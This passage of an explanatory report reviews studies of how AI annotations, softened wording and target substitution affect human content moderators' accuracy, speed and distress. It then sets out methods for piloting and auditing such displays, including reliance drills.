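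The clearest effect was on speed. The two groups with softened wording took about 15 or 16 seconds per comment, including the hatefulness rating, compared with 11 seconds in the other two groups, and these differences were statistically significant. In an hour, the comparison group would review about 332 comments from this set and correctly delete 103. The reveal group would review about 238 and correctly delete 85, despite its higher recall.

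The researchers suggest that softened wording made people slow down and think harder, which could explain the higher recall. But more careful judgement should also have reduced wrongful deletions, and those seem to have increased. Another possible explanation comes from the interviews, where one participant who saw softened wording said she often deleted comments after "imagining the worst-case scenario". Someone who assumes the original was worse than the text on the screen will delete more comments, both rightly and wrongly.

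### Who clicked to reveal the original

The researchers interviewed ten people from each group, including everyone with moderating experience. Half of the ten from the reveal group said they had often clicked to see the original because they couldn't decide from the hidden or softened text alone. One felt that checking the original was part of a moderator's responsibility.

Others clicked only when the missing words could change the decision. One participant revealed the target of the comment about the country's "embarrassing moment" because the same sentence would be hateful if it blamed women but not if it blamed criminals. Another looked up the original wording only when a sentence didn't fit the ones around it.

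A few people avoided the original because they expected it to upset them. One of them, who had worked as a moderator, revealed the original wording only twice and often passed over comments with an offensive tone without checking what they said. Avoiding the original could protect a moderator from the worst language, but it also means judging those comments on the least evidence. A softened insult may sound just as unpleasant whether the writer means it or is quoting it to complain.

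These accounts are less reliable than counts of clicks would be. The paper quotes one participant as saying that he checked everything and, elsewhere, that he rarely checked the original wording, though he may have meant different features. The tool recorded participants' actions, but the paper doesn't report how often the group clicked or whether people who clicked more made better decisions.

Research on disturbing images gives a better idea of how many people want the unaltered version. Lewitzka and Takarangi (2026) let 365 mock moderators choose how to see violent and other distressing pictures. Only 30% chose a blurred or black-and-white version. About half of those who chose the ordinary images said they wanted their decisions to be accurate.

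Their concern was reasonable, at least for strong blurring. *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (Das, Dang and Lease, 2020) compared crowd workers' accuracy with blur they couldn't remove and blur they could lift from parts of a picture. Strong permanent blur lowered accuracy by 27 points. When workers could lift the same blur by clicking or hovering, accuracy was within two points of the level for unblurred images. In *HateBuffer*, accuracy was also lower with permanently hidden targets (0.75) than in the reveal group (0.79), but that gap could easily be chance.

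### Changes of mind after seeing the original

During the interviews, participants looked back at the comments they had judged, and those in the hidden-target and softened-wording groups said they now wanted to delete some they had kept. Many of these comments contained slurs that the tool had concealed, such as derogatory names for feminists, Chinese people and Japanese people.

Covering the target can hide both which group the comment is about and what the writer called that group. Suppose the comment about the neighbours had begun "The spoon-thieves have moved in next door", using an insulting name for Ruritanians. With "spoon-thieves" covered, a moderator would see nothing wrong. A softened version might say "The Ruritanians have moved in next door", which is acceptable. A moderator who saw only that version would reasonably keep the comment, even though the original should be removed.

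Participants in the reveal group could uncover these slurs before deciding. One said that in comments calling Japanese people "monkeys", the hidden noun was itself the hate speech, and that seeing it made him decide to delete them. The researchers think this may explain why the reveal group had the highest recall.

Seeing a concealed slur plausibly changes people's minds, because the slur is new evidence and often decisive, but the study didn't measure how often this happened. The paper doesn't report how many people wanted to change a decision, how many comments they mentioned, or what share of those comments contained a slur. It also reports only what people said they wanted to do, not new decisions they made after reading the originals.

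The interview questions may have led some people to reconsider their decisions. The script asked people in the hidden-target group whether they would have made the same decisions if the targets had been visible, and asked the softened-wording group a similar question about the original comments. Some of the changes could also reflect ordinary inconsistency, because no group judged the same altered comments a second time without seeing the originals.

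People's talk of deleting comments rather than restoring them is weaker evidence than it looks. At the group's average rates, a person with hidden targets would have kept 71 of the 100 comments and deleted 29. If people reversed their decisions at random, they would delete more than two comments they had kept for every one they restored.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) examined a related question, how labels change when labellers see the earlier tweets in a conversation. The same group of people labelled tweets with and without this context, three months apart, and the majority label changed for 12% of the tweets. The context may not explain all of these changes. When the researchers looked at individual cases, they judged the label arbitrary in 14% and saw no particular role for the context in 31%.

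*Toxicity Detection* (2020) used two separate groups of crowd workers to label 250 Wikipedia comments, and only one group saw context. The groups' average labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%). This result can't be used to estimate how often revealing hidden text would change a moderator's decision. Earlier messages often don't affect whether a comment is abusive, but a hidden slur usually does, so revealing a slur should change more decisions than showing context, while revealing an ordinary noun in an acceptable comment should change almost none. The overall rate would depend heavily on how many comments contain a hidden slur.

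### Reliance on the underlined words

Participants who could see the original offensive words often based their decisions on them. One person in the hidden-target group thought that the same opinion could be kept or removed depending on its wording, and said, "I focused on the underlined words". Focusing on offensive words would work for open abuse but could lead people to miss politely worded attacks.

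People who read softened wording more often said they judged the comment as a whole. Some kept criticism that seemed reasoned and deleted attacks that gave no valid reason. One said she had deleted comments mainly for their overall content, such as false news or hatred of a region or race. Several could still guess the original insult from softened phrases such as "a person with foggy mind".

Softening might therefore help in a way the researchers didn't set out to test. If the rude words no longer stand out, moderators may pay more attention to what the comment does to its target. The only evidence for this is people's descriptions of their own strategies, and the reveal group described both approaches.

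The study also can't show whether the underlining helped or harmed anyone, because no one reviewed the comments without aids. The researchers gave the comparison group highlighted targets and underlined words because many moderation tools already use such marks. That group kept 38% of the hateful comments, and might have kept more or fewer in plain text. Some people may have kept comments because they disagreed with the dataset's definition of hate speech.

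The marks were also all correct. Human labellers had marked the targets and offensive words in the hateful comments, and the researchers had checked those marks and chosen the best of GPT-4o's rewordings. An automatic tool would sometimes cover the wrong noun, miss an insult, or soften a phrase so much that its meaning changed. The experiment did not test how often moderators would notice these errors.

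A reveal button helps with these mistakes only if moderators have a reason to use it. The participant who checked the original when a sentence seemed out of place did so because the rewording was clumsy. A current language model would probably reword text more smoothly, giving moderators less reason to check, whereas covering the text at least shows them that something is missing.

### Comments seemed milder, but people felt no better

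| Group | Average rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Mood before and after | Fatigue before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 3.94 | 12.0 → 2.0 | 2.6 → 9.1 |
| Hidden target | 3.56 | 10.7 → 2.7 | 2.3 → 6.2 |
| Softened wording | 3.66 | 10.4 → 0.2 | 2.8 → 8.4 |
| Reveal | 3.58 | 10.4 → −0.3 | 3.8 → 10.5 |

All three groups with altered text rated the hateful comments as less severe than the comparison group did. Because some people give higher or lower ratings in general, the researchers rescaled each person's 100 ratings to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The differences were statistically significant on this scale.

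That result also means that the altered text made hateful and acceptable comments look more alike, not just milder. Each person's converted ratings average 0, and half of the comments were hateful, so a lower average for the hateful comments implies a higher one for the acceptable comments. This smaller gap is better evidence of lost information than the small differences in accuracy.

The mood scale runs from −24 to 24, and higher scores mean that positive feelings outweigh negative ones. Mood fell sharply and fatigue rose in every group, and the groups did not differ significantly at the end. With 20 participants per group, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about six points in mood, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But the two groups with softened wording finished with slightly lower mood scores than the comparison group, which gives no hint that softening helped.

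Participants had a better opinion of the changes. About their mental well-being, 75% of the softened-wording group agreed that the milder language had protected it, and 45% of the hidden-target group agreed that hiding the targets had. The researchers suggest that people with softened wording spent longer with the comments and had to work out what the writers had said, which could have cancelled the benefit. They also note that the sessions were short compared with a moderator's working day.

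The image studies suggest that this gap between what people believe and how they feel is not limited to text. Lewitzka and Takarangi also randomly assigned 309 people to see blurred, black-and-white or ordinary images. Neither change reduced anxiety, bad mood or unwanted memories of the images. People who saw blurred images said they had put a lot of effort into imagining the details. In the other experiment, people who had chosen altered images fared no better, although many believed the images had affected them less.

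How people reveal the original may also matter. Das and colleagues asked crowd workers whether they would feel emotionally drained by the work. About 51% of those who had to click to unblur images agreed, compared with 40% of those who saw ordinary images and 18% of those who unblurred images by moving the mouse over them. Each design had only a few dozen participants, but the results suggest that *HateBuffer*, which used clicks, might be less draining if it revealed words when the mouse passed over them.

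Some participants in the text experiment worried that repeated exposure would change their own opinions. After reading comments that attacked some baseball players, one person in the comparison group began to wonder whether the players had done something wrong. People who saw altered text said it helped them keep their distance from the writers' views. The researchers didn't measure anyone's attitudes before and after the task, so it isn't clear whether opinions shifted in any group.

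### Replacing the target with a fictional character

A tool can also replace the target with an invented one instead of covering it. In *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, Jafari and Allan at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested this by using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model since surpassed, to swap each target and the details connected with it. In their harmless example, a complaint that bakers ruin the best bread recipes became a complaint that hobbits ruin the best recipes for lembas, the bread in Tolkien's novels.

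The 25 participants were university students: nine in a group for women, seven in a group for Muslims and nine in a group for LGBTQ people. Each judged 40 posts in four sessions of ten. Two sessions contained posts about the participant's own group and two about other groups. In each pair, one session showed the original posts and the other showed posts with fictional targets. Participants also rated how distressing each post was, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

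| Posts about | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fictional target | Distress, original | Distress, fictional target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own group | about 0.84 | about 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Other groups | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| All posts | 0.83 | 0.72 | about 0.56 | 0.44 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the other published averages. Overall, accuracy fell by a statistically significant 11 points. Eight in every ten posts were hateful, so flagging every post would have scored 80%, and participants did worse than that with fictional targets. If they were no more likely to flag acceptable posts than before, their recall must have fallen by about 14 points.

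The loss probably comes from the text itself as well as from the people reading it. Jafari and Allan gave five language models 6,161 posts in both forms, and the models' average accuracy fell from about 0.79 to about 0.6. Hate-speech rules protect real groups, so a moderator who sees an insult aimed at hobbits has to guess that the hobbits stand for a protected group before deciding whether the insult breaks a rule.

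Participants also judged the substituted posts less severely under a three-level policy modelled on Facebook's. Average intensity fell from 0.59 to 0.45, although the substitution was supposed to change the target but not the attack. On a platform where penalties depend on severity, this could lead to milder penalties even when moderators correctly recognise the hate.

Accuracy fell by about nine points on posts about participants' own groups and by 13 points on posts about other groups, but only the smaller drop was statistically significant, and highly so. Jafari and Allan conclude that substitution affected people less on posts about other groups, even though the average drop was larger there. The lack of significance is not evidence of a smaller effect, since people's scores may have varied more on those posts.

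The lower distress ratings in the Massachusetts study look more encouraging than the mood results in *HateBuffer*, but the two studies measured different things. The Massachusetts participants rated their distress straight after reading each post, and they all saw both versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. In *HateBuffer*, ratings of individual comments also fell, but mood at the end did not improve. The Massachusetts researchers also asked about distress after each session. The median rise from the start was two points after original posts and one point after substituted ones, but only 12 people gave complete answers.

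Participants were more accurate on posts about their own group, which the researchers attribute to familiarity. The advantage was only about two points on the original posts and six on the substituted ones, and the researchers report no test of it. The groups also overlapped. Eight of the nine LGBTQ participants also identified as women, so some posts about "other groups" were about them too. If the advantage is real, the fact that it remained after substitution suggests that people could sometimes recognise their own group behind the fictional name. This would help them judge the post, but it would also mean that the substitution had failed to hide the target from the people it was most meant to protect.

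## Choosing a display and checking it in use

Whether lower distress justifies a loss of accuracy depends on the platform's main goal for the tool, so a team should first decide whether that goal is faster decisions, fewer missed violations, fewer wrongful removals or less distress. It can then choose the least directive annotation that might serve the goal, pilot it against moderation without annotations, and keep auditing it for as long as moderators use it.

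### Matching the annotation to the goal

Highlights and target tags are the least directive annotations, because they leave the decision open. Intent tags are more directive, and model verdicts are the most directive. The table lists a suggested starting point for each goal.

| Goal | Annotation to try first | What the pilot has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | Tagged phrases, or highlights if posts are long | Fewer seconds per comment, with recall no lower and the false-positive rate no higher |
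| Fewer missed violations | A sentence stating what the comment implies | Higher recall at the same false-positive rate |
| Fewer wrongful removals | A target tag with an entry for public figures | A lower false-positive rate at the same recall |
| Less distress | Softened wording that moderators can reveal | Less distress at the end of a shift, with accuracy no lower |

The evidence behind these suggestions is strongest for tagged phrases, which saved professional moderators time, and weakest for softened wording, which did not measurably improve people's mood in *HateBuffer*.

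Less directive annotations can still mislead. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made tutoring decisions with AI suggestions shown in several formats. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions in any format made more mistakes than people who saw none. Inline highlighting had no notable effect of its own on over-reliance, which mildly supports starting with highlights.

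Showing a model's reasons along with its verdict sometimes helps a great deal. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school entrance test, with answers from ChatGPT-5, choosing the questions so that 60% of the answers were right. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5%, while people who also saw the reasons scored 72.5%, better than the model. On visual puzzles, however, reasons from another model added no benefit. Moderators also work with language, but unlike logic questions, many contested comments have no answer that a careful reader can check.

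### Showing arguments for and against

A team that wants the tool to suggest answers can still choose how they appear. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, compared two ways of presenting suggestions. They asked 450 ordinary users in Germany, not moderators, to report illegal posts on a page modelled on Facebook's reporting form for German law. The cases involved hate speech, banned symbols, incitement to crime and drug sales.

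Each participant saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones. To report a post, they chose the legal provision it broke, gave their reasons and picked an action such as removal. One group of 150 worked unaided, a second saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. For everyone in the last two groups, the AI was right about one illegal post and wrong about the other.

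The researchers planted three kinds of error in the suggested provisions. For example, one post called foreigners parasites who should be driven out, which is incitement to hatred. A near miss would name a closely related offence, such as incitement to crime. A suggestion that was too broad would name a looser category, such as insult or defamation of religion. An irrelevant suggestion would name an offence such as forgery of data. People who saw arguments on both sides were shown the same wrong provision, but with stronger arguments for it.

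| AI's suggestion | Correct with one suggestion | Correct with arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Wrong (all kinds) | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Near miss | about 23% | about 76% |
| Too broad | about 44% | about 77% |
| Irrelevant | about 75% | about 69% |

The last three rows are estimates from the published odds ratios and group sizes, because the paper shows accuracy for each kind of error only in a chart. Among people who saw a single suggestion, near misses lowered accuracy far more than the other kinds of error did. Most people rejected irrelevant suggestions with either display, so the opposing arguments could do little to improve accuracy in those cases.

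When the AI was right, the median report took 204 seconds with one suggestion and 236 seconds, 16% longer, with arguments on both sides. The paper gives no times for posts on which the AI was wrong, so we can't tell whether any kind of AI error slowed people down. It also doesn't give accuracy or time for the unaided group, so the experiment shows which display was better but not whether either was better than working without AI.

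Two trained coders rated participants' reasons on four five-point scales, including depth of reasoning and coverage of the legal requirements. The ratings did not differ reliably between the three groups or between the three kinds of error. Unaided participants scored slightly lower on all four scales, which conflicts with the abstract's claim that a single suggestion can make people's reasons worse than in unaided reporting.

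Showing arguments on both sides raised accuracy by 28 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 4.7 points when the AI was right, though the drop could be due to chance. By the break-even rule, this display is the more accurate choice if the model is wrong on more than about 14% of posts. If the model is wrong less often, a single suggestion would be faster and about as accurate.

The study is hard to apply to moderation for several reasons. The researchers excluded people who reported harmless posts, so the results don't cover wrongful reports. Only 71 of the 300 people with assistance saw the posts that incited hatred, or about 12 for each combination of display and error. Many provisions had only weak or placeholder arguments, so participants may have used the ones with fuller arguments as a shortlist. Moderators would also have little time to weigh several provisions, which is also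 a problem with GPT-3's arguments for both sides.

### Asking for an answer first

Moderators can't anchor on an annotation they haven't seen, so a tool could ask for their decision before showing it. In the best-known experiment on this idea, reported in *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

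Taken together, the three slower designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs found the right ingredient 27% of the time instead of 8%. People without any AI were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so the slower designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than clicking a button.

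Overall accuracy was almost the same with the slower designs (57%) as with immediate suggestions (56%). If people gained 19 points when the AI was wrong, they must have lost about five when it was right. With a model that is wrong on only 10% of comments, the same changes would lower overall accuracy by two or three points. Participants tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from the AI's mistakes.

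Experts who answer before seeing an AI's advice may barely use it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment from the start, and eight recorded their own first. After seeing the AI's assessment, those eight revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of the answers that conflicted with it.

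The radiologists who answered first were more accurate than the others when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%), counting only the findings with the most reliable reference labels. The study was small, so these differences may be due to chance. Those who answered first averaged 189 seconds per X-ray, against 191 for the others, but times varied so much that a real delay could have gone unnoticed. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, which in moderation would remove a useful safeguard.

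In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people worked on visual puzzles, then saw answers from an AI that was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose only from 37% to 50%, although they knew how accurate the AI was. The more confident they were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch. This looks like under-reliance, but everyone answered before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether that order caused it.

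None of these experiments concerns moderation, and the study of offensive sentences by Freitas dos Santos and colleagues didn't compare the two orders. Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues (2023) provide the nearest evidence in *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media*. They found that an AI's predictions influenced people's judgements of posts. The influence grew over time but was weaker when people had to give reasons for their assessments.

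Having moderators answer before they see the annotation makes most sense where a wrong decision has serious consequences and the model is often wrong. It is unsuitable when the annotations are meant to save time, because moderators still have to judge each comment unaided. A platform could also require a first answer on a small random share of comments, so that it regularly collects unaided decisions to compare with the assisted ones.

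### Marking only the hard comments

Moderators need little help with an obvious slur or a birthday greeting, so a tool could annotate only difficult comments. This would save reading time and might stop moderators from getting used to agreeing with the model. But the model is also more likely to be wrong on difficult comments.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, the kind on which the researchers thought human judgement mattered most. The AI was right on only 46 of them. Seeing its leading answers made people much more accurate on those 46 but gave no meaningful gain on the other 76, where people adopted the AI's wrong answer more often than not. The AI's 38% accuracy across all 122 questions is far below the 71% break-even point in the earlier worked example.

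People did not show the same over-reliance when they answered smaller questions without seeing the AI's answers. For hard comments, a moderation tool could similarly show moderators the questions "Who is this about?" and "What does it accuse them of?" instead of supplying tags. Another approach, *Venire*, predicts which cases a team's moderators are likely to disagree on, so that several people can review them.

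Moderators may also take a missing mark as an all-clear, as people seemed to do with highlights. Fogliato and colleagues' AI flagged a finding if its score was at least 60%. When the score was just below that, radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported the finding 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those who answered before seeing the flags. The difference could be due to chance, but it is consistent with radiologists treating a missing flag as an all-clear. Seeing the tool make mistakes may not stop moderators from relying on it. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, found that people kept relying on the labels even when some were wrong or missing. A tool that marks only some comments should therefore show "not checked" on the rest.

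The opposite policy is to use the model only where it is confident. For their visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues calculated what would happen if the AI's answer counted whenever it clearly preferred one option and the person's answer counted otherwise. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the AI's probabilities. They calculated this afterwards from the same answers, so the true benefit may be smaller. The policy would also automate the easy decisions, which a platform may not be free to do.

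### Stating how often the model is wrong

A tool could tell moderators its error rate. This is easy to do, but people don't seem to make much use of the information. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) asked 281 people to predict the outcome of loan applications with help from an AI that was 75% accurate. Explaining that figure with familiar comparisons didn't help people follow the AI when it was right and rely on their own judgment when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people overestimated their own skill.

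He et al. also describe earlier experiments in which people predicted whether someone would want a second date. When people weren't told the model's accuracy, they agreed with it about 75% of the time. Telling them it was 60% or 70% accurate made no difference, and telling them it was 90% or 95% accurate raised agreement only to about 80%. This increase disappeared once people had seen how the model actually performed.

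If a platform does state an error rate, it should be measured on the moderators' own queue. A narrower statement, such as "Of the last 200 comments tagged 'derogation', 60 were acceptable", might be more useful, but these studies didn't test one.

### Running the pilot

Before any moderator sees the annotations, the team can run the model on the live queue and compare its output with specialists' decisions. A sample of 400 comments is enough to estimate an accuracy of around 80% to within four percentage points. If the model is right on only half of the queue, the team can stop without showing moderators the annotations.

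The pilot can use the within-person design described earlier, with comments from the live queue. The team should write down beforehand what measurable result would count as success, such as saving at least one second per comment with recall no more than two points lower. A small team may need to combine results from several months to detect accuracy changes of a few points.

A pilot of a few days could miss the growing influence that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues observed, so the team should compare the first week with later ones. After launch, it should keep a small random share of comments without annotations so that it can still check a year later how moderators decide on their own.

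### Auditing with comments already decided

After launch, the main risk is that moderators stop noticing the tool's mistakes. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose testing for this by secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice, much as companies test their staff with fake scam emails. In their medical example, about one email in a thousand would contain a planted error, and the system would stop doctors from sending it. They haven't tested whether such drills reduce over-reliance.

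Moderation teams can avoid most of the risk of testing by using comments that specialists have already ruled on. The tool records the moderator's answer but doesn't act on it, so the test doesn't remove or restore any user's post. Each test still makes a moderator read a few more hateful comments.

Suppose a team finds 600 already decided comments that the model annotated wrongly, and a second specialist confirms each error. Because these are real mistakes, they should include the near misses that misled people most in the reporting study. The team shows a random 300 with the wrong annotation and the other 300 with none. Thirty moderators each get one of these comments a day for 20 working days, ten with annotations and ten without. A moderator who reviews 800 comments a day spends less than a minute of that day on the test, and the extra errors are too rare to make anyone suspicious.

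Moderators decide 90 of the annotated comments wrongly (30%) and 60 of the unmarked ones (20%). The difference and its 95% interval are

$$(0.30 - 0.20) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{300} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{300}},$$

which is 10 points, with a range of about 3 to 17. The wrong annotations therefore probably do cause mistakes. The unmarked comments show that moderators would have made two-thirds of the mistakes anyway. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone, but a drill with no unaided comparison can't establish that.

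If the annotations' effect varies between moderators by about 10 points, the range widens slightly, to about 2 to 18. It widens more if the team measures missed hate and wrongful removals separately. With 150 comments of each kind in each arm, the same 10-point difference would have a range of about 0 to 20. A team that wants both measures should collect 300 comments of each kind in each arm.

An audit this size is too small for judging individual moderators. A moderator who matches the group's average would make about three mistakes on ten annotated comments, but could easily make one or five by chance. Hunter and colleagues suggest warning people who fail a drill and sending those who fail repeatedly on a course, which would be unfair on so little evidence. They also warn that drills can make staff anxious or too distrustful of good advice. Telling moderators that audits happen, reporting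 only team results and explaining the errors afterwards should reduce anxiety. To check for excessive distrust, the team can include some comments with correct annotations and see whether moderators start rejecting those annotations.

### When to change or remove the display

A 10-point loss in accuracy isn't reason enough to remove the display, because it applies only to comments with wrong annotations. If those make up 20% of the queue, moderators make two fewer correct decisions per 100 comments. The display still improves accuracy overall if it adds more than 2.5 points on the other 80 comments, though it would need to add just over four if the true loss were 17 points.

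The pilot gives the best estimate of that gain, because confirming a gain of 2.5 points would take about 4,000 comments in each arm. If the pilot found a gain of one point, the display makes decisions worse overall, and the team should remove it unless the time saved is worth the extra errors. If the gain was ten points, the display is still useful, and the team should keep it and try to reduce the errors it causes. It might drop the tag that causes most of them, replace a single verdict with arguments on both sides, or ask moderators for their own answer before they see the display on the affected comments. The team should audit a changed display on new comments and remove it if there is still a net loss.

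A rise in missed threats justifies hiding the annotations immediately while the team investigates. So does a cluster of errors about one target group, even if average accuracy looks fine. If the estimated loss ranges from −4 to 10 points, the test hasn't shown that the display is safe, because a 10-point loss is still possible. The team should then test more comments until the range excludes any loss it couldn't accept.

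A team may also need to remove a harmless display if it no longer serves its goal. Tags adopted for speed have no purpose once moderators work just as fast without them, which the team can check by timing moderators on the comments kept free of annotations. A new model or a change in policy can alter both the benefit and the harm of annotations, so either is a reason to repeat the audit.
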